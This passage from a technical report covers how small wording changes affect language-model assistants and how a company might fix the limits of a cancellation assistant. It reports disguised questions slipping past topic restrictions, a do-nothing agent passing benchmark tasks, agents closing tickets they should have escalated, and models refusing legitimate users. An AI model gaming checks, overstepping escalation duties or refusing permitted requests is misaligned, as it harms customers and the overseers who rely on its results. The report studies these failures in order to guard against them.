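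Sadrieh compared both with eight baselines on the same four models and 11 test datasets. Three baselines trained on one template per dataset, three arranged several templates in different ways, and two added an objective meant to make the model robust. The next table compares Prompt-TIES with the most accurate baseline overall, which shuffles all templates and examples together. Variance is measured on an item's score across templates, so an item that is fully right under half its templates and scores zero under the others has a variance of 0.25.

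| Model | Weights trained | Score, shuffled | Score, Prompt-TIES | Variance, shuffled | Variance, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | All | 52.2 | 50.0 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | All | 54.8 | 54.1 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 65.8 | 64.3 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | LoRA | 59.9 | 55.0 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance on the small models but lost about one or two points. On the larger ones, it helped little or not at all and lost up to five points. Sadrieh suspects LoRA is the cause, because its updates don't share a set of coordinates in which signs can be compared.

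The halving also depends on how the answers are scored. When the model only ranked the listed answers, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by 8% on Llama 3.2 1B and 2% on Qwen3 0.6B. Sadrieh prefers the measure that showed the halving because deployed models generate text. That is a fair argument for a chatbot's replies, but for an assistant that ranks three permitted actions, the reduction should be closer to the smaller figures.

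The method did not improve results for the worst templates much either. Across all methods, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 34% to 57% of average performance. On average, 54% of the variation within items came from particular combinations of template and item, so no single template was best for every item. This limits how much a company can gain by searching for a better template.

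Prompt-TIES also has to store a separate gradient for each template, which takes more memory. Sadrieh did not tune its learning rate or test it on typing errors, long answers or models with more than eight billion parameters. For now, it is an option for a company that fully trains its own small model.

### Training for equal outputs

Training can also penalise a model directly for treating two wordings differently. With two wordings of one item, a typical objective is

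loss = error₁ + error₂ + β · D,

where D measures how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are and β sets the weight of the penalty. If D is zero, the model gives the same probabilities under both wordings.

The results conflict. Seleznyov and colleagues found that adding the penalty to LoRA increased the spread and lowered accuracy on every model. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that it made the Llama models more consistent on familiar tasks, but that this advantage disappeared on new ones. By contrast, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) trained a model that scores robots' movements to give equal scores for paraphrased instructions, and both its consistency and accuracy improved substantially.

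Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained models to answer consistently across prompt templates without using labelled answers. For each item, the model answers under 4 to 15 templates. If more than half the answers agree, the model is trained to give that answer under the other templates too. Otherwise, the item is skipped. On Qwen 2.5 3B, agreement between templates rose by 11.6 points on average across 11 datasets, and the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false answers, rose by 8.9. Most of the gain carried over when they trained on one dataset and tested on another, although all the datasets were English classification tasks.

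This method could suit a company with thousands of unlabelled customer messages and one narrow job. Its weakness is that the majority answer may be wrong.

### Converting free text into a fixed form

A company that can't retrain its model can change the model's input instead. A converter, usually a smaller language model, turns the customer's message into a form with fields such as "action: cancel", "subscription: Premium" and "date: today". The main model receives only the form. "I want to cancel my subscription" and "please end my plan" become identical inputs if the converter handles both correctly.

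The sensitivity may move to the converter. Suppose the main model succeeds with 98% of correct forms, and the converter fills in 99% of forms correctly for the first phrasing and 85% for the second. If every wrong form leads to a failure, the whole system succeeds 97% of the time with the first phrasing and 83% with the second. A test that starts from finished forms would miss this 14-point gap.

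*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) measured this effect in computer networks. Its converters turned requests such as "at least 4 CPU cores" into fixed requirements, and had to reject requests that were ambiguous, contradictory, garbled or unsupported. The researchers rewrote 716 requests in three ways: with chatty sentences around them, in a different order, and as a hurried list with typing errors. They then tested four small models with four prompts each.

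Rewording lowered the converter's rejection rate for invalid requests in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 18.8 points. It also lowered the F1 score on valid requests in 14 combinations, by up to 9.4 points. Chatty sentences made garbled requests look normal, while reordering and lists hid contradictions. With worked examples in the prompt, three of the four models lost at most 2.5 points in F1, but their rejection rates still fell by 4.4 to 11.4 points.

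Wrongly accepting a request is especially dangerous because the form hides the error. A customer might write "end my plan today, but make sure I can still use it next month". If the converter writes only "action: cancel, date: today", the main model never receives the contradiction. When the converters in Ahmed and colleagues' study wrongly accepted a request, they most often kept one readable part and dropped the rest. The researchers recommend worked examples and a rule-based check of the finished form. The cancellation service could also show customers the form and ask them to confirm it.

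The converter's output also varies with the wording of its own instructions. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.913 on a tool-use task under one prompt and 0.551 under a neutral rewording. The company therefore has to test the converter's template as well as the customers' phrasings.

Rewriting a message as cleaner free text carries similar risks, but it can repair surface errors. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, had two small models clean up instructions with typing errors or swapped words before following them. This reduced the loss of accuracy from those errors by 42% on average, compared with 33% for voting over several rewritten versions.

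But a rewrite can also remove a word needed to find the right document. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) reworded 648 financial questions before a document search, and the results got worse for 34.7% of them and better for 18.8%. In one case, the rewrite changed "transfer" to "rollover", and the search no longer found the relevant document, which used only "transfer". A search of a company's help pages could miss the right page if the page says "end your plan" and a rewrite replaces those words.

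### Consistently wrong answers

A remedy can make a system more consistent by making it fail every time. To see how voting can do this, suppose there are two possible actions, and each of five templates independently gives the right one with the same probability. The flip rate is the chance that two separate attempts at the same request produce different actions.

| Success with one template | Success with a vote of five | Flip rate, one template | Flip rate, vote of five |
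|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| 20% | 6% | 32% | 11% |

The vote makes both kinds of request equally stable, but it helps the first customer and harms the second. In practice the templates' errors overlap, so both effects would be smaller.

Hejabi and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. After training, the model's agreement between templates rose from 59.5% to 65.1%, but its average F1 score fell from 35.4 to 29.8. They reported F1 beside agreement because a model that gives the same answer to everything has perfect agreement. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* deals with the same problem by excluding items that fail under every template from its variance. This prevents a model from scoring well by failing consistently, but the measure then omits those failures, so accuracy still needs to be reported beside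 it.

The company should therefore compare the assistant before and after any remedy on the same fresh set of requests and report the success rate for each style alongside the flip rate. It should also read the conversations that used to succeed at least sometimes and now always fail. If the flip rate falls from 11% to 5% because the assistant now pauses every angry customer's subscription, the remedy has made the service worse.

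## Writing the operating envelope

Once the company has made the assistant as robust as it practically can, it has to decide where customers may rely on the assistant. An operating envelope states these decisions as limits that a tester can check. For example, if the assistant still succeeds in only 86% of conversations with angry customers, the company can accept that rate, pass those customers to staff, or make the assistant ask for confirmation before it acts.

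### What carries over from automated driving

Makers of automated vehicles call these limits the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they intend a vehicle to drive itself safely, such as motorways in daylight without snow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and Khlaaf argues that assessors should likewise examine general-purpose models one use at a time. The proposal sorts each use by its application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and language, and the assets at stake. These headings help an assessor look for hazards but offer little help with the wording of prompts.

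The comparison with driving is weakest for wording. Engineers can list road types and weather conditions, and a vehicle can detect most of them with maps, cameras and rain sensors, but nobody can list the sentences customers might send. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different sequences of 20 words, and even the small fraction that make sense are far too many to test. Difficult sentences also share no obvious feature that a rule could exclude. A rule against driving in fog removes a known cause of failure because fog degrades nearly every camera image, but "end my plan" looks no harder than "cancel my subscription" until someone tests both.

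Driving domains are less precise than this contrast implies. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the concept isn't well defined, and that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions. A rule about rain describes the vehicle's surroundings, but the neural network receives pixels, and the limits at those two levels don't always match. No driving domain lists every image the camera may record, and a chat envelope can likewise specify the language, the channel and the type of account without listing every possible sentence.

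In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend describing the input space for each application. They consider it practically impossible to describe the input space of a foundation model, a general model on which developers build applications. One of their examples is a model that reads about a coin and has to say which side is up. Its domain is texts with at most two flips, and anyone can count the flips before the model answers. A limit such as "customers with one active subscription" can also be checked beforehand.

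For the free text that remains, the company can restrict what customers send, promise a success rate, or specify how the assistant handles doubtful requests.

### Restricting the input

A fixed template, a form or a set of buttons gives the firmest control. If customers choose from three actions and five subscription types, there are 15 combinations, and the company can test each one many times. But some customers won't find their case among the options. Someone who wants to cancel for a relative who has died will either pick the wrong button or give up, and testing the 15 combinations won't reveal either problem.

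Limiting the assistant to certain topics still lets users type freely, so something has to decide whether each message is on topic. Often the model itself decides, following its standing instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works by giving 20 open models the instructions for 21 specialised assistants. They sent each assistant questions within its remit, plain exam questions outside it, and the same exam questions rewritten to look on topic. The table shows results in English for four of the models.

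| Model | Accepted questions within the remit | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

On average, the models missed 12% of the plain off-topic questions and 71% of the disguised ones. Of these four models, Mistral 24B refused the most disguised questions, but it also turned away more than a quarter of legitimate users, and more than half in Hindi. The disguises were deliberate, so the 71% is a poor guide to how the models would handle ordinary customers, though those customers do mix topics innocently, as in "before you cancel my plan, can I deduct the fee from my taxes?" An allowed-topic rule is a reasonable instruction for the assistant, but a poor basis for a promise unless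 a separate check enforces it.

### Promising a success rate

A statistical promise lets users word their requests freely and specifies how often the system will succeed over a described population of requests. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, takes this approach. It draws prompts at random from a stated distribution and calculates a confidence interval for the success rate.

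*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the population with an operational profile, a concept from software engineering that gives the relative frequency of each kind of input in actual use. It defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks under that profile without any failure. If one task doesn't affect the next, this probability falls as tasks accumulate, just as strict accuracy falls with more wordings. The method covers only tasks that start in a fresh session, because memory and tool use make successive outcomes depend on each other. The cancellation service can meet this condition fairly well by treating each whole conversation as one task, provided the assistant remembers nothing from earlier customers.

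The profile matters because the average depends on the mix of requests, as it did with the two cancellation phrasings. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example where two careful testers report 94% and 86% for the same image classifier because one tested it mostly on images of cats and the other mostly on images of dogs. The figure is 90.7% for the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany.

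For more complicated settings, Wiesbrock suggests stating how often each condition occurs and how the conditions affect each other, then having software calculate the frequency of every combination. The subscription company could record that 60% of customers write from a phone and that phone users send shorter messages. This is much less work than estimating by hand the frequency of every combination of device, length, tone and subscription.

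The promise holds only under the conditions it was based on. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives certificates for models that check other models' outputs for safety. These certificates hold only while the checked model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and distribution of prompts stay the same. A success rate can also be high even when the assistant usually fails one group, such as speakers of a particular dialect.

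### Confirming, handing over and refusing

A procedural duty covers unforeseen requests by specifying what the assistant must do when it shouldn't proceed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying company agents, has the agent clarify when the request is ambiguous, abstain when it lacks evidence, and escalate when an accountable person should decide. If a customer with two plans writes "Cancel my plan", the agent should ask which one. It should abstain if the account lookup fails, and refer a disputed payment to a member of staff. Recording all three cases as "could not help" would hide whether the problem lay in the customer's wording, the database or the company's rules.

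A rule such as "escalate when uncertain" can fail because a model can be wrong without showing any uncertainty. In the medical paraphrase tests, changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answers. A better trigger is a fact that ordinary software can check. Song's method gives each required piece of evidence a status, such as resolved, empty, failed or out of date, and forbids the agent to treat a failed lookup as "none found". For example, if the billing database times out, the assistant mustn't tell a customer that there is no subscription to cancel.

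Missing information needn't always stop an assistant from answering. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a checker based on the Alvarado score, which doctors use for suspected appendicitis. When some inputs are missing, the checker calculates the range of scores still possible. In one test case the range was 3 to 8, which could not support a diagnosis. In another it was 7 to 9, which is high risk whatever the missing value is. A refund rule could work the same way. If the purchase date is missing but no refund is due on any possible date, the assistant can answer. If the refund could be €0 or €40 depending on the date, it should hand the case over.

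Every such duty takes time, and people get used to it. Customers who must confirm each step will start clicking without reading, and staff who receive too many easy cases have less time for hard ones. The envelope therefore needs a limit on unnecessary handovers. Song's method tracks an "avoidable-abstention rate" alongside the rate of prohibited actions.

### Checking a limit before the system acts

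A limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a request falls within it without looking at the result. Yin requires an operational design domain to be a condition on the inputs, declared in advance. "Polynomial equations of degree four or lower with real coefficients" qualifies, because anyone can check an equation before solving it. The requirement rules out a domain such as "whatever the solver solves," within which the solver could never fail by definition.

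Suppose the assistant succeeds in 900 of 1,000 conversations, and the company promises to handle "clear requests". If employees read the 100 failures afterwards and call 80 of them unclear, the success rate rises from 90% to 98% (900 of 920). This can happen even when the employees are honest, because a request that the assistant misunderstood naturally looks ambiguous in hindsight. The company can prevent this by promising to handle requests "typed in English, by a logged-in customer with one active subscription", since nobody has to judge whether such a request was clear.

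Yin's condition comes from a stricter setting than customer service. It supports guarantees that a checker has missed nothing, which are possible only for properties that a formal system can decide. Yin concludes that, for questions about the open world, a checker can at best confirm correctness against evidence, and sampling can reveal failures but can't prove that none remain. Declaring the limits in advance fixes which conversations count in the success rate, but it doesn't guarantee success within those limits.

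Some useful limits, such as the language of a message, depend on meaning and need a classifier. The company can still use these limits if the classifier runs before the assistant, its decision is final for scoring, and the test includes its mistakes. If the language detector lets a Dutch message through and the assistant mishandles it, the service has failed. Yin also recommends testing cases just outside the boundary. A tester would send messages from customers with two subscriptions, or messages half in English and half in Spanish, and check that each goes to staff.

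Some conditions become known only after the first reply. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different stages. In their example, a care robot receives an acceptable instruction to visit three rooms, and a later check finds that one of them is closed for a clinical procedure. The system removes that visit and continues with the rest of the plan. Their architecture also limits how independently an agent may act within its domain, which tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. Under similar limits, the cancellation assistant could look up accounts and explain terms freely but would have to stop for a check before changing anything.

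### What domain certification covers

Most limits on what a system may say are based on tests. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) instead offers a mathematical bound on the probability that a model gives a particular off-topic response, whatever the prompt, including prompts written to trick it.

Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The large model proposes a response y to a prompt x with probability L(y | x). The guide, which never sees the prompt, gives the same response a probability G(y). If N is the number of tokens in the response and k a threshold, the system accepts the response only if

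log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN.

Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. An accepted response must satisfy L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), so over T attempts the probability that the whole system gives it is at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear in this bound, so no choice of words can raise it. For example, suppose the guide gives each token of a ten-token response about cooking a probability of 1%. With k = 2 and one attempt, the system will produce that response with a probability of at most 2²⁰ · 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

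The bound applies to each unwanted response separately. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that answers ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year, and they suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so this bound is low enough for a single unwanted response. But with 1,000 different unwanted responses, each with that bound, the total could in principle reach about 315 a year. Nobody can list all the forbidden responses, so the researchers calculate the certificate from a finite sample of off-topic text.

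Stricter bounds also block more good answers. With a medical question-answering model, a bound of 10⁻⁵ made the system reject 15% of legitimate responses. The score on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, counted only correct answers that the guide accepted. It fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

A certified response can still be wrong. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a normal reply from a tax chatbot. Because the guide isn't given the question, the system might give the same reply to "How often should I shower?" They add that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A guide trained on subscription chats would rate "your plan ends on 30 June" and "your plan ends on 30 July" almost equally normal. The certificate could keep the cancellation assistant from giving cooking advice, but it wouldn't prevent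 a wrong end date or a wrong command to the billing software.

### Mapping where reliability drops

To decide where the limits should lie, the company needs to know how performance changes as conditions get harder. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, measures this as a surface,

R(k, ε, λ),

where k is the number of repeated runs that must all succeed, ε the amount of rewording and λ the intensity of tool faults. A run succeeds if the final state of the database is right, whatever the agent wrote on the way. The point at which R falls below an acceptable level marks a possible edge for the operating envelope.

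Gupta tested agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% under the heavier of two levels of rewording, and to 84.0% when tool faults were added. In customer support, the agents sometimes closed tickets they should have escalated, which is a reason not to leave escalation to the agent's judgement.

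These figures are weak evidence about current agents because both models are old, each condition had only two runs per task and agent, and the heavier rewording went beyond paraphrase by adding irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. The approach is more useful than the numbers, particularly because it tests combinations. The success rates below for the cancellation assistant are illustrative.

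| Customer's message | No tool faults | Faults in 10% of calls | Faults in 20% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| Reworded | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| Reworded, with a correction halfway | 92% | 88% | 83% |

If the minimum success rate is 90%, the assistant meets it with the hardest messages and no faults, and with the usual wording and the most faults. An envelope with separate limits for wording and faults would also permit the hardest messages with the most faults, where the success rate is 83%. The company could instead have the assistant stop accepting requests when more than 10% of recent tool calls have failed, and hand over whenever a customer corrects a request while there are any faults.

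### Setting a tolerance from the cost of an error

How many failures are acceptable depends on what they cost. Mock and colleagues point out that the same software for recognising people might switch on a porch light or help a driverless train stop in time. For the cancellation assistant, suppose the company will accept an average error cost of €0.50 per request and divides that budget among three kinds of error. If b is the budget for one kind, c the cost of each such error, and r the share that a human reviewer catches before it does harm, the tolerated error rate is

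p = b / (c · (1 − r)).

All the figures below are illustrative.

| Error | Cost of each | Budget per request | Tolerated rate, no review | Tolerated rate if review catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary handover to staff | €4 | €0.20 | 5% | Not applicable |
| Confirmation sent, but subscription still running | €25 | €0.20 | 0.8% | 4% |
| Wrong subscription ended | €100 | €0.10 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

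Without review, the tolerated errors add up to 5.9% of requests, so the assistant has to succeed at least 94% of the time. With review, the company can tolerate five times as many of the two serious errors, but only if reviewers catch 80% of them. The company should measure that share by slipping known errors into the reviewers' queue. At €1 per request, review would also cost twice the whole error budget.

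To keep most of the errors from falling on one group of customers, the company might decide that no style of message may cost it more than twice the budget. That limit allows an error rate of 11.8%, so the assistant must be right at least about 88% of the time for each style. The illustrative test result of 86% for angry customers is below this minimum, and the average of 92% is too low for the overall budget. The company can't exclude angry customers, because anger is hard to detect reliably before the first reply. It has to improve the assistant or add a safeguard for everyone.

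Testing alone can't establish very low error rates. By the same reasoning as for the 59 wordings, showing that the assistant ends the wrong subscription in less than 0.1% of conversations takes about 3,000 test conversations without such an error. Customers can check each proposal themselves if they have to press a button that names the subscription and its end date before anything happens. If they catch 80% of wrong proposals, the assistant can propose the wrong subscription in up to 0.5% of conversations, and about 600 test conversations without an error are enough to show that it stays below that rate.

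Some harms shouldn't be traded off in this calculation. Khlaaf's scheme rates hazards by frequency and by severity, from minor to catastrophic, though Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating frequencies for AI systems remains an open problem. Cancelling the wrong film subscription is a minor error. If the company also sold emergency alarms to elderly people, cancelling an alarm service by mistake could lead to a death, so the assistant shouldn't be able to cancel one at all.

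### An illustrative envelope for the cancellation assistant

Song's method sets a target of 100% success in repeated trials for prohibitions and at least 95% for ordinary quality. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) similarly distinguishes hard rules, which an agent may never break, from soft rules, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. The following envelope uses both ideas, with illustrative figures. Song uses "operating envelope" only for limits on time, cost and tool use, plus security prohibitions, but here it covers all the conditions of the promise.

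| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | One dated model version at medium effort, with version 14 of the operator's instructions and version 6 of the template. Any edit, even to punctuation, suspends the promise until the company has tested the new version. |
| Entry checks, before the first reply | Typed message on the website, in English, of at most 1,000 characters, from a logged-in customer with exactly one active subscription. Fewer than 10% of recent tool calls have failed. |
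| Population of requests | All conversations that pass the entry checks. The test uses a random sample from the past three months: 400 requests to cancel and 400 others, such as questions about terms and requests to pause. |
| Success | The billing record shows the right status and end date, nothing else in the account has changed, and the customer has received a correct answer or confirmation. An unnecessary handover counts as a failure. |
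| Minimum average | 94% for requests to cancel and 94% for the others, taking the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. |
| Minimum for each style | 88%, calculated in the same way, when the same requests are rewritten as plain, polite, curt, hesitant and angry messages. |
| Serious errors | Fewer than 0.8% false confirmations. Fewer than 0.5% proposals to end a subscription that the customer wants to keep. |
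| Forbidden under any wording | Changing an account before the identity check, changing another customer's account, ending a subscription before the customer presses the button, and refunding more than €50. The billing software blocks all four. |
| Soft rule | If the assistant states a wrong date or price, it must correct it in its next reply and before the customer presses the button. |
| Doubtful requests | One clarifying question, then a handover. If a lookup fails, the assistant says so and hands over without guessing. |
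| Outside the limits | The assistant changes nothing and passes the conversation to staff. If nobody is available, the system records the time of the request, and the cancellation takes effect from then. |

The billing software blocks the forbidden actions because no test of wordings can show that a model will never attempt them. The tester still has to try each one to confirm that the software refuses it. The rule for requests outside the limits matters to customers as much as the success rate does. If that rule were "contact support", someone could end up paying for another month because their message was 1,001 characters long.

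### How a bad system could comply

A shorter version might read, "The assistant handles clear cancellation requests reliably, never ends the wrong subscription and refers difficult cases to staff." An assistant that refers every customer to staff would satisfy that version.

Some benchmarks contain this mistake. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench. In one kind of task, a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should check the booking and refuse. The test mainly checks that the booking hasn't changed, so an agent that never looks at it also passes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing is enough to pass only five of the 115 retail tasks.

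Other bad assistants would get past other careless phrases.

| Bad assistant | Wording it would satisfy | Rule that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels for everyone who writes | "Succeeds in 94% of conversations", if 95% of customers want to cancel | A separate minimum for other requests |
| Pauses every subscription | "Treats all wordings alike" | Success depends on the right billing record |
| Sends confirmations and changes nothing | "Confirms every cancellation" | The test reads the billing record |
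| Fails often, and the company calls those requests unclear | "Handles clear requests" | Entry checks run before the first reply |

The company can try out a draft by writing a short program for each of the first three, plus one that hands over every conversation, and running the full test on them. If any program passes, the draft needs another rule.

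## What current laws and standards ask for, and what a certificate could say

The subscription company set the limits in its envelope itself, so a regulator or business customer may ask whether any recognised law or standard requires the same tests. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has no rule on rewording prompts. The closest is in a non-binding US draft. The table shows the position in December 2026.

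| Text | Status | Testing over several wordings |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 | In force, but the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No mention, though general duties may imply it |
| EN 18286, quality management | Published, with legal effect since October 2026 | Covers the developer's procedures, not a system's scores |
| EN 18229-4 and EN 18229-5, accuracy and robustness | In preparation | No draft listed yet |
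| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Not among its three basic requirements for evaluations |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, voluntary | Suggested, through sensitivity analysis |
| International Network's guide | Published, voluntary | Omitted for test prompts, suggested for the rubrics of model judges |

### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy and robustness, applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. An AI system can also be high-risk as part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I. The cancellation assistant belongs to neither group, so Article 15 doesn't bind the company, though it must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. Article 15 would bind a provider that sells a system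 for ranking job applications.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life, but it gives no figures. "Consistent" here refers to levels of performance over time, not to equal treatment of equivalent wordings. A system that always ranks 97% of applications correctly in one layout and 80% in another is consistent in that sense.

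The article's fourth paragraph is a better basis for testing several wordings. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. If a system ranks two applicants differently because one writes "I ran a team of six" and the other writes "I managed six people", the more natural reading seems to be that the system is inconsistent. A provider could object that neither applicant has made an error. The duty doesn't apply yet, so this reading remains untested in practice.

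Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test a high-risk system before they put it on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit its intended purpose. A minimum success rate over a described population of requests is one such threshold. If the intended purpose includes reading free text from the public, a provider would struggle to defend a test that uses only one wording of each request.

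The instructions for use must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, they must include the robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Suppose, for illustration, that the ranking system agrees with expert reviewers on 93% of applications in its standard layout and 85% in the layout that a customer's software produces. A provider that knows about this gap can't declare only the 93%. If it never tested a second layout, it would still have difficulty calling the gap unforeseeable, because researchers have published large layout effects since 2023.

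These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reasons include delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities.

A system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear what counts as significant for a language model system. Changing the separator between worked examples is a small edit, yet Su and colleagues found that it can move a score by tens of points. Judging a change by its measured effect would fit the purpose of the rule better than counting the characters changed, but a provider would then have to test every edit to know whether its system was still exempt.

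### The missing standards on accuracy and robustness

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the European Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal after checking that they reflect the law. A system that complies with one has a presumption of conformity. The Commission explains that this means the authorities have to prove a breach, instead of the provider having to prove compliance. According to the Commission's request for the standards, the presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses.

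The Commission requested standards in ten areas, with accuracy and robustness as separate items. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC fell behind schedule. In October 2025, they adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

EN 18286 is the only standard adopted in support of the Act so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first such standard. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning the procedures the provider uses to develop, check and maintain its AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October.

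The accuracy and robustness standards are much less advanced. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on both EN 18229-5, on robustness (project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*), and EN 18229-4, on accuracy. Neither entry lists a draft. By contrast, the part on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national members for comment in May.

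The August date may make the work look newer than it is. An older DIN entry still titles Part 2 of the series "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary describes transparency. The committee seems to have moved accuracy and robustness into parts of their own, perhaps with some of the existing text. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview from July, lists Part 2 as transparency, so anyone looking up "Part 2" should check which subject they have found.

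EN 18286 took about a year to get from the start of its public enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the accuracy and robustness drafts would have to enter public enquiry around the end of 2026 to be in place by December 2027. If they are late again, providers of high-risk systems will have to find their own ways to show that they meet Article 15.

Even a finished standard may not specify how many wordings to test. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises the plan for the accuracy part as terms, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. A document that has to cover both X-ray software and chat assistants is unlikely to go into detail about customers' phrasing. ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard in preparation, looks more promising by its title, since Portail Qualité lists it as covering evaluation methods for accurate natural language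 processing systems.

### The code for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. It has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it creates no presumption of conformity. Its Safety and Security chapter covers severe risks from the most capable models, so it wouldn't apply to a company that builds a cancellation service on such a model.

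The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects what the test set out to measure and not a fault in the test, such as a misread answer. External validity means that results under test conditions carry over to real conditions. Reproducibility means that others can get the same result by repeating the evaluation.

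A developer could meet the first and third requirements by scoring a single wording correctly and publishing the prompt. External validity is harder to show with one wording, because a model that fails to explain a dangerous procedure under one phrasing may still explain it under another. For this kind of test, the highest score across wordings matters most, since someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one phrasing that works. For a cancellation service, the lowest scores matter more.

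### NIST's draft and the Princeton comment

The draft of AI 800-2 goes further than the European texts on wording. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites the draft's discussion of prompt sensitivity and of sensitivity analysis (repeating a test with one setting changed to see how much the result changes). The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, and that changes in format can shift results at random or in one direction. An evaluator who follows the draft would either vary the format or state that the margin of error doesn't account for it.

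NIST closed the comment period on the draft on 31 March 2026 and doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December. Since the draft, it has published AI 800-3, its report on statistical models. It has also moved on to other subjects, most recently in the draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February.

The Princeton researchers, whose team also runs the reliability tracker, want the final version to treat reliability as its own objective alongside capability. They divide it into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, a system's ability to predict its own failures, and safety when failures occur. They point out that NIST's general framework for AI risk already treats "valid and reliable" as the base for every other quality. The framework defines reliability as performing as required, without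 failure, for a given time under given conditions, which a benchmark score from a single run doesn't measure.

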